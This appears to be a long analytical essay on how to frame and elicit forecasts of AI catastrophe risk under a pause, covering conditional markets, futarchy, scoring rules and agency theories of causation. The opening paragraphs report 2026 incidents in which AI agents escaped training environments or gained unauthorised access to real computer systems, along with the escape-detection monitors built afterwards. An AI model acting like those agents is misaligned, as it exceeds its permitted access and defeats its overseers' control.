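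When OpenAI resumed training, it did so under new restrictions. It had set two conditions for restarting, which were to confirm that the gap was closed and to test its defences further. In those tests its own agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains frontier models without live internet access. It says it will continue to do so until better safeguards justify a change, but it has not described those safeguards (Engadget, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It also decided never to resume training the model whose agent had got out. Anyone who asks about "a pause like OpenAI's" has to say whether the question includes these lasting restrictions.

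Anthropic's halt followed its disclosure on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and a further incident that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 4 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for "several weeks". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic wrote that most reinforcement learning had resumed with a new monitor that detects attempts to escape. Some environments were still awaiting human review or a better version of the monitor, and Anthropic gave no date for resuming them.

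AISI also stopped its own highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and it could resume most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This might also be called a pause, but stopping evaluations has quite different effects from stopping training. It prevents accidents during the tests but delays any warnings they would have produced.

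These halts all followed incidents, so they illustrate the arrow from alarm to pause. An earlier Anthropic decision illustrates the path through private tests. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, after staff found that flawed environments were appearing faster than they could fix them. No public incident prompted the freeze. Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

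The halts also came with new safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring, for instance, uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Such safeguards are a mediator, and count towards the effect of a pause, if the halt gave engineers time to build them that they would otherwise have lacked. If the incident would have led OpenAI to build them even without a halt, they are a separate consequence of the incident.

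### How far these are from a treaty

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter called for a much larger pause than any of these. This section covers it alongside OpenAI's September halt and a hypothetical treaty.

| | OpenAI, September 2026 | Open letter, 2023 | A possible treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who halts | One company | All AI labs | Every state with large data centres |
| What they halt | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Any training run above a set amount of computing power |
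| How long | 6 to 11 days | At least six months | Twenty years |
| Enforcement | The company's own decision | Public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if labs do not act quickly | Inspectors and chip controls |
| How it ends | The company is satisfied with its new controls | After at least six months spent on shared safety protocols | Expiry, or a vote of the members |

The LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* makes the same contrast between the 2026 halts and the demands of PauseAI, a campaign group. According to the post, neither company was "fully pausing", and PauseAI wants a far broader and longer pause. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, around the time of its halt, which the author thinks had finished training some time before.

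Who halts may be the most important difference. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination between governments and industry and a way to verify compliance. It has done the first and says the world would benefit from the second. Condon reports that Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. A forecaster who heard "if there is a pause" that week could have pictured a halt in one company, one country or two countries.

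Nobody compelled the companies to halt or could have stopped them from restarting. When OpenAI delayed Astra, it informed the administration "voluntarily", according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause training if its models outran its ability to control them. Outsiders learned how OpenAI's second halt had ended only on 23 October, more than three weeks after the restart, when the company described it in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

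The letter set a minimum length, whereas the 2026 halts ended when the companies judged that conditions were met. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, prefers conditions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her argument that pacing is about labs giving themselves "enough time" to reach reasonable safety standards, not about a fixed delay. The advantage of a condition is that the halt lasts longer when the problem is harder. But the length is then no longer part of what is imposed. It depends on how dangerous the systems turn out to be, so a forecaster who learns that such a halt is still going after a year has evidence of greater danger. The question also has to specify who judges the condition, since a company under commercial pressure may be satisfied sooner than an outside inspector.

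The work that continues during a halt affects the restart. If developers stop only their largest training runs, they can go on buying chips and improving their methods, and the first run afterwards may produce a larger jump in ability than the one they postponed. OpenAI is pacing in another way by holding back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it mentioned in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) in November. Withholding a finished model does not stop the company from training its successor.

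### When the order itself changes the risk

A complete description of the pause still leaves open how it comes about. The philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), set out what has to be true for something to count as an intervention on one variable with respect to another. Applied to a pause, an intervention must meet four conditions:

- It causes the pause.
- It overrides the usual causes, so that whether there is a pause no longer depends on alarms or anything else.
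- It affects the risk of catastrophe only through the pause.
- It is independent of every other cause of catastrophe that acts by a route that bypasses the pause, such as danger.

(Woodward's conditions do not mention human choice, whereas the philosopher Huw Price ties the idea of causation to the standpoint of an agent.)

A secret lottery that developers have to obey would meet all four conditions. OpenAI's halts fail the second and fourth, because an incident caused them and was evidence of danger. An order from a frightened government fails the fourth for the same reason.

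Even an order that has nothing to do with danger can fail the third condition. Suppose a president announces an immediate halt in an emergency broadcast. Foreign governments may conclude that AI is about to become a decisive weapon, and speed up their own programmes. To test whether that reaction is an effect of the pause, imagine that the developers quietly ignore the order. If foreign governments would speed up anyway, they are reacting to the announcement, which affects the risk of catastrophe by a route separate from the pause. If they would speed up only on seeing American laboratories fall idle, they are reacting to the pause, and the forecaster should already have included this in her 30%.

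If the broadcast raises the risk in dangerous worlds from 30% to 36%, imposing the pause by broadcast leads to catastrophe in 0.37 × 0.36 = 13.3% of worlds, compared with 11.1% for the pause alone and 18.5% for no pause. A president who can only halt development by broadcast should use the 13.3%, because the 11.1% is the risk if development slows without the broadcast. The fear could instead lower the risk, for instance by persuading legislators to fund safety research, and the figure for the broadcast would then be below 11.1%.

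### A template for the question

The alternative to a pause needs as much detail as the pause does. "No pause" could mean an unrestricted race, compulsory safety audits, or the conditions of 2026, in which companies sometimes halted for days or weeks by their own choice. A question that covers all of this could take the following form:

> Suppose that [method] makes [who] stop [what] from [date] until [date or condition, and who judges it]. [Means] will enforce the pause, and [what may continue] will go on. Nothing about the danger of AI led to this. What is the probability of [outcome] by [date]? What would it be if [method] had instead imposed [alternative]?

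Filled in, it might read:

> Suppose that a binding lottery makes the United States and China stop all training runs above 10²⁶ operations from 1 January 2028 until 1 January 2031. Joint inspections of large data centres enforce the pause, while safety research and the use of existing models continue. Nothing about the danger of AI led to the pause. What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100? What would it be if the lottery had instead imposed yearly safety audits with no limit on training?

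## Asking forecasters and markets for interventional figures

Forecasters can give an evidential figure even when the question precisely asks for an interventional one. Someone who reads that a binding lottery has halted all large training runs may still picture a world where people are frightened, since that is when halts usually happen, and answer 22.4% when her own beliefs imply 11.1%. Carefully chosen questions can prevent this error in a single forecaster, or at least expose it. Getting interventional figures from markets is harder, because traders who understand the question perfectly will still bet on the evidential figure if the rules pay them to.

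### Asking one forecaster

One method is to ask the forecaster for the component probabilities and do the arithmetic for her. The alarm example needs five numbers: the chance of an alarm, and the risk with and without a pause, both after an alarm and without one. Weighting the risks by the chance of an alarm then gives the imposed figures without her having to think about lotteries. Asking her how likely a pause is in each case provides a check, because her answers together imply an overall risk (14.8% in the example). If she has already published a P(doom) of 5%, at least one of her answers needs another look.

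The drawback is the number of questions the forecaster has to answer. She must give eight numbers instead of five if an alarm can be mild or severe, and seventeen if the great powers may or may not be cooperating as well. The final figure can also depend heavily on a number she has hardly thought about. Because most worlds have no alarm, raising the risk with a pause in those worlds from 3% to 6% adds 2.1 points to the risk under an imposed pause, while raising it from 30% to 33% after an alarm adds only 0.9.

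Asking about a pause imposed by lottery takes one question per policy, but the forecaster has to average over the alarm and no-alarm cases in her head. A control question that asks how likely it is that there has been an alarm, given a pause imposed by lottery, shows whether she has understood. Her answer should still be 30%. If she says something near 72%, she is treating the lottery's pause as a sign of danger, and her figure for the risk will be too high. Some people also find the scenario so odd that they start forecasting how the world would react to government by lottery.

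The remaining method is to fix the information on which the government decides. The question might say that a serious incident has happened, list what the public and the government know about it, and ask for the risk if the government pauses that day and if it does not. The forecaster should then answer 30% and 50%. A real government would be in a similar position, since it will know whether there has been an alarm. But the figures apply only to that situation, and if she suspects that a government that pauses has also seen bad secret test results, her figure for a pause still reflects them. The question can remove this second problem by adding that, given everything on the list, a coin toss decides whether the government pauses. This combination is probably the best single question, and the fixed-information and coin-toss questions can be asked separately as a check.

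### Combining several experts

The parts can come from different people. A political scientist could estimate how often alarms lead to pauses while a safety researcher estimates the risk from dangerous systems with and without a pause, as long as they mean the same thing by "alarm" and "pause".

Experts' views are harder to combine when each view is complete, because averaging in the wrong order can create a confounder that none of the experts believes in. Suppose two experts agree that a pause has no effect and that pauses happen at random. The first thinks a pause is fairly likely and AI is dangerous, while the second thinks a pause is unlikely and AI is fairly safe.

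| | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Second expert | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Their probabilities averaged, then conditioned | 30% | 17% | 8.4% |

The last row averages the experts' probabilities for each combination of pause and catastrophe and then computes the conditional risks. The risk is twice as high given a pause because conditioning on a pause gives more weight to the first expert, who is also the more pessimistic one. Averaging each expert's own interventional figures gives 11% with or without a pause, which matches both experts' belief that a pause doesn't change the risk.

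The same order works for experts who draw different diagrams. Each should use their own diagram to turn their beliefs into an interventional figure before anyone averages the results. Merging the diagrams instead can fail, because one expert may draw an arrow from pause to alarm and another from alarm to pause, and the merged diagram would then contain a loop.

### Why cancelled bets give the evidential figure

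In a conditional market, traders bet on an outcome and the market cancels all bets unless a stated condition comes true. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed using such markets to advise on decisions in an April 1996 post, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026). He calls it futarchy when a government or other organisation runs itself this way. Voters or owners choose the goals, and traders bet on which policy would achieve them. Hanson says that trials have begun in the last few years.

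Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe, with a refund if there is no pause. (Nobody could collect after an extinction, so imagine a milder catastrophe for now.) A buyer's expected profit is

P(pause) × [P(catastrophe | pause) − price].

Because the ticket is refunded if there is no pause, the trader gains or loses money only if a pause happens. On average, she profits by buying at any price below P(catastrophe | pause) or selling at any price above it. In the alarm example, the break-even price is 22.4 cents.

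A trader who priced tickets at the interventional figure would lose money, even if she understood exactly what a pause does. Suppose she sells a ticket for 11.1 cents in each of the 10,000 worlds. She gives refunds in the 7,500 worlds without a pause. In the other 2,500, she keeps $277.50 and pays out $561, for a loss of $283.50.

Such a market can also be built without cancelling bets. Hanson's slides, *Conditional Markets*, split a dollar into claims on each combination of events, such as "war and a troop movement". Dividing the price of that claim by the price of "a troop movement" gives the probability of war given a troop movement. For a pause, the claims would cost 5.61 cents ("catastrophe and pause") and 25 cents ("pause"), which again gives 22.4%. The slides already list "decision selection bias", Hanson's name for the gap between such prices and the effects of decisions, as a potential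 problem.

Prices in conditional markets are hard to interpret. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022) discusses a play-money market on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The prices implied an 18% chance with a no-fly zone and 5.4% without one. Dynomight thinks the obvious explanation, that planes would clash and the war would escalate, is probably right. But a declaration could also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had realised, and so more likely to do other dangerous things.

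The gap can arise even when nobody has secret information. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the LessWrong user Anders_H, describes seven equally likely states of the world before an American election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. North Korea launches a nuclear attack in two of them, and by assumption the winner has no effect on this. The confounder is whether Kim Jong-un is still in power, which he is in two of the three states where Clinton wins and two of the four where Bush wins. Under either winner, half of the states with Kim in power end in an attack. The market therefore gives a one in three chance of an attack under Clinton and one in four under Bush, although every trader knows that the true figure is two in seven either way.

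Anders_H considers running a separate market for each combination of candidate and confounder values, then combining the prices by adjustment. With ten yes-or-no confounders and two policies, that means 2,048 markets for the risks alone, almost all of which would refund everyone. A commenter replied that the number need not grow so quickly if the causal diagram has few arrows. Even so, traders would have to agree on the confounders before anyone could write the contracts.

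### The two coins

Dynomight's best-known example is meant to show that a market could still have this problem even if the government promised to follow the prices. Such a promise might seem to solve it, because nothing except the prices, and therefore no confounder, would influence the decision.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads, so coin A is the better bet for heads by one percentage point. Traders can buy a ticket on each coin that pays $1 for heads. When the markets close, someone flips the coin with the more expensive ticket, and holders of the other ticket get their money back.

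But suppose traders will learn which kind of coin B is before the close. If it always lands heads, its price will rise to nearly a dollar and it will be flipped. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and ticket holders will get refunds. Traders can therefore make money on a B ticket bought for less than a dollar, with no risk of losing any, so the price should rise far above 59 cents. Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, ran this experiment under a rule that he would reveal the coin a day before the close. The site's newsletter post *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders soon bid coin B up to 90%.

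In this version the early prices are misleading but the final ones are right, because by then everyone knows about the coin. Dynomight then designed a version in which the final prices can be wrong too. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that someone reveals coin B. The two are equally likely to come first, so if B is the more expensive ticket, its value U before the reveal satisfies

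U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × U).

The first term covers the case where the market closes before the reveal and someone flips B without knowing what the reveal would have shown. The second covers the case where the reveal happens first, after which the contract on B either pays a dollar or is refunded. Solving for B's price gives about 74 cents. That is higher than A's price, so if the market closes before the reveal, the worse coin gets flipped. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one point, but the loss can be much larger, since by the same formula B's price would still be higher than A's if B's chance of heads were only 43%.

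Defenders of futarchy have a good answer when the market closes at a known time. If a trader who knows nothing special about B makes the last bid and puts B above A, her bid may cause the decision to flip to B, in which case she has overpaid for a 59% chance. So nobody should push B into the lead without believing in it. When the closing time is random, nobody knows which bid is last, and a buyer at 74 cents breaks even on average.

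The Manifold newsletter calls the example an edge case, comparable to gerrymandering in an election. The example needs exact odds, a reveal before the decision and a market that settles itself. The exact odds are artificial, but a reveal before the decision is more plausible for AI, since a failed safety test between the bet and the decision would have the same effect. The newsletter also reports a more encouraging experiment, in which traders used a conditional market to choose moves in rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles. The traders won 4–3, although Tumbles knew his own moves and could bet for part of each round. A single close match is very little evidence either way.

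### Timing, insiders and the option to wait

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in both coin markets are badly biased and that following them naively would be a mistake. He argues that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set the price and the decision takes that information into account, so it disappears if the decision immediately follows the price, with no new information in between.

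The alarm example supports Hanson's advice on timing. If bets open before anyone knows whether there will be an alarm, they trade at 22.4 cents with a pause and 12.2 without. If they open after an alarm, just before the government decides, they trade at 30 cents with a pause and 50 without. If they open when the deadline arrives without an alarm, the prices are 3 and 5 cents. In both late markets the bet with a pause is cheaper, and the difference is the real effect of pausing. Following Hanson's advice therefore serves the same purpose for a market as fixing the information does for a forecaster.

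It also has the same weakness when the decision-maker has information that traders lack. In the variant where developers halt work because of private tests, a late market with no alarm would still trade at 18 cents with a pause and 2.2 cents without one. Hanson's remedy is to publish what the decision-makers know or let the people who know it trade. Letting them trade is awkward for AI because the people with access to the tests work for the companies that a pause would halt, and those companies might gain more by preventing a pause than they could lose in the market.

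If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson suggests holding a market just before each possible date, with "wait" as an additional option. In the coin example, if waiting were certain to reveal B, it would be worth 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84 cents, compared with 60 cents for A and 59 cents for B. Traders who expect to learn more would then bet on waiting and would no longer inflate the price of B.

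Anders_H had described a similar design in 2015, in which a government makes an absolute promise to follow the market on a fixed date. In practice, he noted, this would limit the government to one measure of success, since two measures might favour different policies. For AI policy, that measure would have to include both the catastrophe and all the losses from a pause.

In an earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson examines how often the bias would matter without these precautions. He imagines a board that will learn exactly what its company would be worth with and without its chief executive, and will choose the better option. Traders have to value each option by averaging over only the cases where the board will choose it. Under one pattern of uncertainty, the prices favour keeping the chief executive when the traders' information favours dismissal. Hanson tried many other patterns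 and concluded that such reversals are rare.

That may hold for chief executives, but pauses are an unfavourable case. In the alarm example, the decision depends strongly on the danger, and the danger affects the outcome far more than the decision does, so the reversal can occur without an unlucky pattern.

### When traders' beliefs about the market matter

Some critics think that good timing is not enough, because a market can produce a confounder of its own. Suppose a government always follows the market's prices, and traders all expect the market to approve a pause in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of harmless ones. Since 37% of worlds are dangerous, 70% of the worlds with an approved pause would be dangerous, compared with 13% of the worlds without one. Tickets on catastrophe would trade at about 21 cents with a pause and 6.4 cents without, so the government would reject the pause even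 though it cuts the risk by two fifths in every dangerous world. In the same way, the market could reject a rescue package for an economy because traders would take its approval as a sign of crisis, and could approve an extravagant monument because they would take its approval as a sign of prosperity.

On this view, decision markets are parasitic on the organisations they govern. Traders use bets about a policy to profit from what they know about underlying conditions, and the organisation is harmed by the bad policies that result. A trader who ignored the shared belief and bet only on the policy's effect would lose money, so no trader has a reason to correct that belief.

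The argument shows that such a belief could sustain itself, but not that traders would come to hold it. It is weakest at the moment of decision, because if the prices determine the decision, someone who can see the closing prices learns nothing more from the decision itself. Traders can learn something from approval only if they bet before the prices settle or if the prices don't reveal what other traders know. The bias should therefore be small when everyone has much the same information and large when information is scattered. Information about the dangers of AI is scattered, which is the main reason to want a market on the subject, so the bias in such a market should be large.

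### Betting only on random decisions

Randomising the decision removes confounding, whatever its source. Dynomight suggests announcing a roll of a 20-sided die. If it comes up 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and the decision-maker is free to choose, including by following the prices. If it comes up 20, the bets stand and a coin flip determines the decision. Traders make or lose money only when the decision is random, so in the alarm example the tickets trade at 11.1 cents with a pause and 18.5 cents without.

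The bets have to be conditional on the die roll, not only on whether a pause happens. In Hanson's milder version, an organisation randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt, because cancelling a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. Suppose a government cancels one in 20 pauses in this way. If the bets cover all worlds without a pause, the risk in those worlds rises only from 12.2% to 12.6%, far below the 18.5% under an imposed ban on pauses. The rise is small because the 125 random cancellations are pooled with 7,500 ordinary worlds without a pause. A commenter on Hanson's post made essentially this objection.

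If a separate market covers only the random cancellations, its price is 37.4 cents. The price for pauses that go ahead is still 22.4 cents. The two prices are comparable because only chance separates the two groups, and they imply that the pause cuts the risk by two fifths. This estimate applies only to worlds where the government wanted a pause, but those are the worlds where it needs the estimate.

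Dynomight also describes a version in which the size of the bets varies. If the price favours the policy, the policy goes ahead and bets are their normal size. Otherwise, it goes ahead only if a ten-sided die shows a ten, in which case every bet is ten times as large. A trader's expected stake is the same either way, so she has no reason to care which side of the threshold the price ends up on.

Random decisions have a downside even when they are rare. After an alarm, a government that would otherwise have paused has a 2.5% chance of not pausing if it uses the 20-sided die. In the example, that raises the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point. With a 1,000-sided die, the increase is a hundredth of a point.

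But a 1,000-sided die would cancel the bets 99.9% of the time, which gives traders little reason to take part. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a LessWrong post, recommends this cancellation rate and works out the subsidy it would require. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which chooses by evidential probabilities.) If a $10,000 subsidy is enough to attract traders to an ordinary market, this one needs $10 million, which the sponsor gets back unless the die picks that market. Insurance against the 0.1% chance of losing the $10 million could cost around $10,010. Alternatively, a sponsor with 1,000 questions could run a market on each, let traders use the same money in all of them, and settle one at random.

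Commenters on the post pointed out that under these schemes traders' money earns no interest while it is tied up in a bet that will probably not count, and that the bet is very risky when it does. Manipulation is also cheaper. A company that wants to make a pause look dangerous could commit $1 billion to pushing the price up, with only $1 million at risk on average. The post's defenders reply that the subsidies are 1,000 times larger too, so other traders would gain as much on average from correcting the price as in a normal market. This works only if those traders have a lot of capital. Another proposal is to sell them claims that pay $1 only if the die selects the market. These would cost about a tenth of a cent each, and traders could post them as collateral in place of cash.

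Randomisation works only for decisions that the person rolling the die can carry out. One commenter gave the example of someone who wants to know what would happen if Apple sued him, but can't make Apple decide by coin flip. Another noted that a person can randomise whether to attempt something difficult, but not whether the attempt succeeds. A government could use a die to decide whether to halt training at home or to propose a treaty, but not whether other countries sign.

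Hanson has suggested betting on outcomes given a nearly tied election, where the winner is almost a matter of chance. Bets on a pause could similarly stand only if the legislature decides it by one or two votes. The prices would then describe only worlds where legislators are almost evenly split, which may be atypical, and a close vote may itself cause problems.

### Forecasts that change the policy they are about

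Another difficulty is that a forecast can change the outcome when a government acts on it. After the severe alarm in the medical section, the risk is 70% without a pause and 42% with one. Suppose the government pauses if the official forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then leads to a pause and a risk of 42%, and any other forecast leads to no pause and a risk of 70%, so no single number can be correct. A conditional forecast of 42% with a pause and 70% without one is correct whatever the government does.

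Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when this solution is available. In their main example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads to social distancing, which prevents the cases. They prove that if we know only the causal diagram, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist exactly when the condition d-separates the forecast from the outcome, meaning that once we know the policy, the forecast tells us nothing more about what will happen.

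A forecast about a pause could fail this test in two ways. Publishing "70%" might frighten developers into working more carefully even if nobody orders a pause, so the forecast would affect the risk other than through a pause. The decision to pause might also depend on secret test results as well as on the forecast, which makes the pause a collider. If a government pauses despite a reassuring forecast, it has probably seen something alarming, so the risk given a pause would depend on what the forecast had been. Including the test results in the condition would fix this second problem, as it does for a single forecaster.

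The forecaster also needs a reason to be honest. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true beliefs. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a catastrophe, 0 for none), where lower is better. This works for weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather. But suppose the government follows a forecaster's advice and she wants the lowest Brier score. If she honestly reports a 42% risk with a pause and 70% without one, the government pauses and her expected score is 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.244. If she instead claims that the risk with a pause is 90%, the government does not pause, and her honest 70% gets an expected score of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. She gets a better score by steering the government towards the more dangerous policy, because its outcome is easier to predict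 and her false 90% is never tested without a pause.

Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule avoids such problems in general, and they offer two remedies. One is to tie the forecaster's reward to the decision-maker's success. A forecaster who earns more when there is no catastrophe wants the government to pause, but any pair of probabilities that ranks a pause as safer would achieve that. Adding a suitably small Brier score gives the forecaster a reason to report accurate probabilities too. This remedy requires the same separation between forecast and outcome.

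The other remedy is to score an unbiased estimate of the squared distance between the forecast and the probability that it brings about. For instance, if f is the forecast and y₁ and y₂ are two independent outcomes under the same policy, (f − y₁)(f − y₂) has an expected value of (f − p)², where p is the true probability. An accurate forecaster then expects a score of zero whether or not the policy is predictable, so she gains nothing by steering the decision toward a predictable one. Boeken and colleagues compare their approach with an older method that chooses every option at least occasionally and gives more weight to the rarely chosen ones, much like Dynomight's bets with larger stakes.

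### Forking a simulated world

A simulation can supply what these methods lack, because its operators can stop it on a given day, copy it, impose a pause in one copy and let both continue. The copies have the same alarms, private tests and governments up to that day, so the pause accounts for any systematic difference between them afterwards. ForecastBench-Sim, a benchmark from June 2026, uses this idea by forking a simulated world under an intervention and scoring forecasts against what happens in the fork.

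Such a test can identify a forecaster who confuses the two readings. If a simulation followed the alarm example and its operators imposed a pause on thousands of copies, a forecaster who said 11.1% would have an average Brier score of about 0.099, while one who gave the evidential 22.4% would score about 0.112. That difference would be easy to detect over enough copies.

But the simulation's designers wrote the rules that determine what a pause does. A good score shows that a forecaster can work out the effects of an intervention in that world, which is a useful skill, but it does not show that a real pause would have the same effects.

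Scoring rules, by contrast, use real-world outcomes, but only for the policy that somebody chose. The remedy with two independent outcomes needs the same situation to occur at least twice. Conditional markets with random settlement can draw on many small decisions, such as whether a company should delay a product, but nobody would be left to pay the winners of a market on human extinction.

When a catastrophe can happen only once, we learn little about a forecast's accuracy even from seeing whether it happens. Suppose one forecaster put the risk given a pause at 11.1% and another put it at 18.5%, a lottery then imposed a pause, and no catastrophe followed. That outcome is only 1.09 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second.

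## Agency theories of causation and the policymaker's standpoint

If a lottery or coin toss decides whether there is a pause, a forecaster can't treat the pause as a sign of danger. A minister deciding whether to order a pause may not need this randomization, because she learns nothing about how dangerous AI is from her own decision. Several philosophers have based theories of causation on this feature of choice. Roughly, these agency theories hold that A causes B if someone could bring about B by bringing about A. They explain how a minister and an outside analyst with the same beliefs can give different figures for "the risk if the government pauses" and both be right.

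### Ramsey's observation

In 1913, Bertrand Russell called the law of causation "a relic of a bygone age". He argued that advanced physics has no use for causes, and that its basic laws do not distinguish past from future in the way that causation seems to. Nancy Cartwright replied in 1979 that people need the notion of a cause to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. In one of her examples, a life insurance company's customers may live longer than other people, but buying a policy does not make anyone live longer.

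According to Price's inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?*, Frank Ramsey's 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality* shows how to accept both points. Ramsey considered a person who is choosing what to do. For her, the choice has no bearing on the probability of any past event, but for somebody else, or for herself when she looks back, it can be "a sign of the past".

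Price explains this by the conflict between knowing something and choosing it. It is odd to say "I know I'll vote for Obama, but I'm still making up my mind", because nobody can treat a question as both answered and open for her to decide. Ramsey applies the point to degrees of belief as well. Someone deliberating cannot treat what she knows as evidence about what she will choose, so she cannot treat her choice as evidence about those things either.

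According to *Epilogue*, a chapter on Ramsey's pragmatism, Ramsey meant this as a "psychological analysis" of causal judgement and thought it was a mistake to ask about the metaphysics of causation. Later philosophers had the same idea, apparently without knowing of his manuscript. In 1940 R. G. Collingwood described a practical sense of "cause", in which a cause is something people can use to control nature. *Causal Interactionism* (Van Aken 2018) illustrates this sense with eating vitamin C to prevent scurvy. Douglas Gasking defended a similar view in 1955. In 1971 Georg Henrik von Wright wrote that to think of a relation as causal is to think of it "under the aspect of (possible) action".

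### Agent probability

Many philosophers have tried to define a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect. On this definition, a low barometer reading would count as a cause of storms. In the alarm example, a pause would count as a cause of catastrophe, because the observed risk is 22.4% with a pause and 12.2% without one. Price (1991), in *Agency and probabilistic causality*, argues that a probabilistic theory can avoid such spurious causes if it appeals to agency and effective strategies.

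Peter Menzies and Price worked out the idea in a 1993 paper, "Causation as a Secondary Quality". They defined the agent probability of B given A as a conditional probability that the agent assesses on the supposition that A comes about "ab initio, as a free act of the agent concerned". *Ab initio* means "from the beginning", so the agent supposes that A starts with her act and does not follow from whatever usually produces it. The agent probability is then the probability that B would hold if she chose to make A true.

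They called A an effective means to B when

P(B | A) > P(B | not A),

where both terms are agent probabilities. On their account, A causes B if and only if making A happen would be, in this sense, an effective means to B for an agent who was free to choose it.

If someone freely chooses to push the barometer's needle down, a low reading no longer makes a storm more probable, so the reading is not a cause of the storm. In the alarm example, the risk of catastrophe is 11.1% given a free choice to pause and 18.5% given a free choice not to. On this definition, not pausing is therefore a cause of catastrophe, and pausing helps to prevent it.

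The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the test slightly differently, comparing the agent probability of B given A with the unconditional probability of B. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a pause would prevent catastrophe in half of all worlds and cause it in the other half, and governments always know which kind of world they are in and choose correctly. The unconditional risk is then zero, but an agent without their knowledge would face a 50% risk whether she paused or not. Pausing and not pausing would therefore both count as causes of catastrophe under the encyclopedia's test, but neither would under a test that compares the two options with each other.

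### One sentence with two correct numbers

Suppose the result of a safety test will come out at noon, with a 30% chance of being bad enough to count as an alarm. As in the alarm example, the government pauses in 60% of cases after an alarm and in 10% of cases otherwise. That evening, an analyst abroad will learn only whether the government has paused.

At nine in the morning the analyst says, "If the government pauses today, there is a 22.4% chance of catastrophe." He is right, because 72% of the pauses he might hear about would follow a bad result.

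At the same hour, the minister considers ordering a pause without waiting for the result. Her order would not make a bad result more likely, so she leaves the chance of an alarm at 30%. The risk if she orders a pause is therefore 11.1%, the same as for an imposed pause. If she repeated the analyst's sentence with 11.1% as the figure, she would also be right.

The minister's probability is conditional on a pause, like the analyst's, and she reaches it without the do-operator. It still equals the interventional figure because, from her standpoint, her choice has no connection with the alarm.

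| Who is asking, and when | If there is a pause | If there is no pause |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, at nine | 22.4% | 12.2% |
| Minister, at nine | 11.1% | 18.5% |
| Minister, after a bad result | 30% | 50% |
| Minister, after a good result | 3% | 5% |

The minister's figure for a pause rises from 11.1% to 30% at noon because she has learned that the result was bad. But at nine she and the analyst know the same things, and their figures differ only because she is choosing whether to pause and he is predicting what she will choose.

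Either of them can also adopt the other's standpoint. Ramsey noted that a person can predict her own future action, as when she wonders whether she will keep up a resolution, but only by dissociating herself from her future self. At nine the minister can ask what risk she would assign if she learned in the evening that she had paused after all. The answer is 22.4%, because she would probably have paused in response to a bad result.

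The analyst can imagine that the decision is his. Price mentions the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that counterfactual reasoning comes from using the skills people need for real choices to think about imaginary ones. If the analyst imagines ordering the pause at nine, he will also get 11.1%. The lottery question serves the same purpose for people who find it hard to imagine being a minister.

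### Who is choosing

According to Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, any deliberator regards some matters as directly under her control and others as things she can achieve indirectly by a suitable choice. She treats everything else as fixed, including whatever she knows or could find out before she chooses. On this account, a person's conditional probabilities can stand in for interventional ones only for matters she takes herself to control.

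A legislator, for example, controls only her own vote. Whether a pause passes also depends on her colleagues, some of whom may have seen classified test results. If she reasons that a pause would pass only if those colleagues were worried, her estimate of "the risk if the pause passes" is evidential, like an onlooker's, even though she is helping to decide. A government considering a treaty is in the same position. It can choose whether to sign, but other countries' signatures may be evidence of what their intelligence services have found.

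A minister may also have no choice about whether to pause. If a law requires a pause after every failed safety test and forbids one otherwise, she has nothing to deliberate about when she signs the order, and the order is evidence, even to her, that a test has failed.

### Free acts that carry evidence

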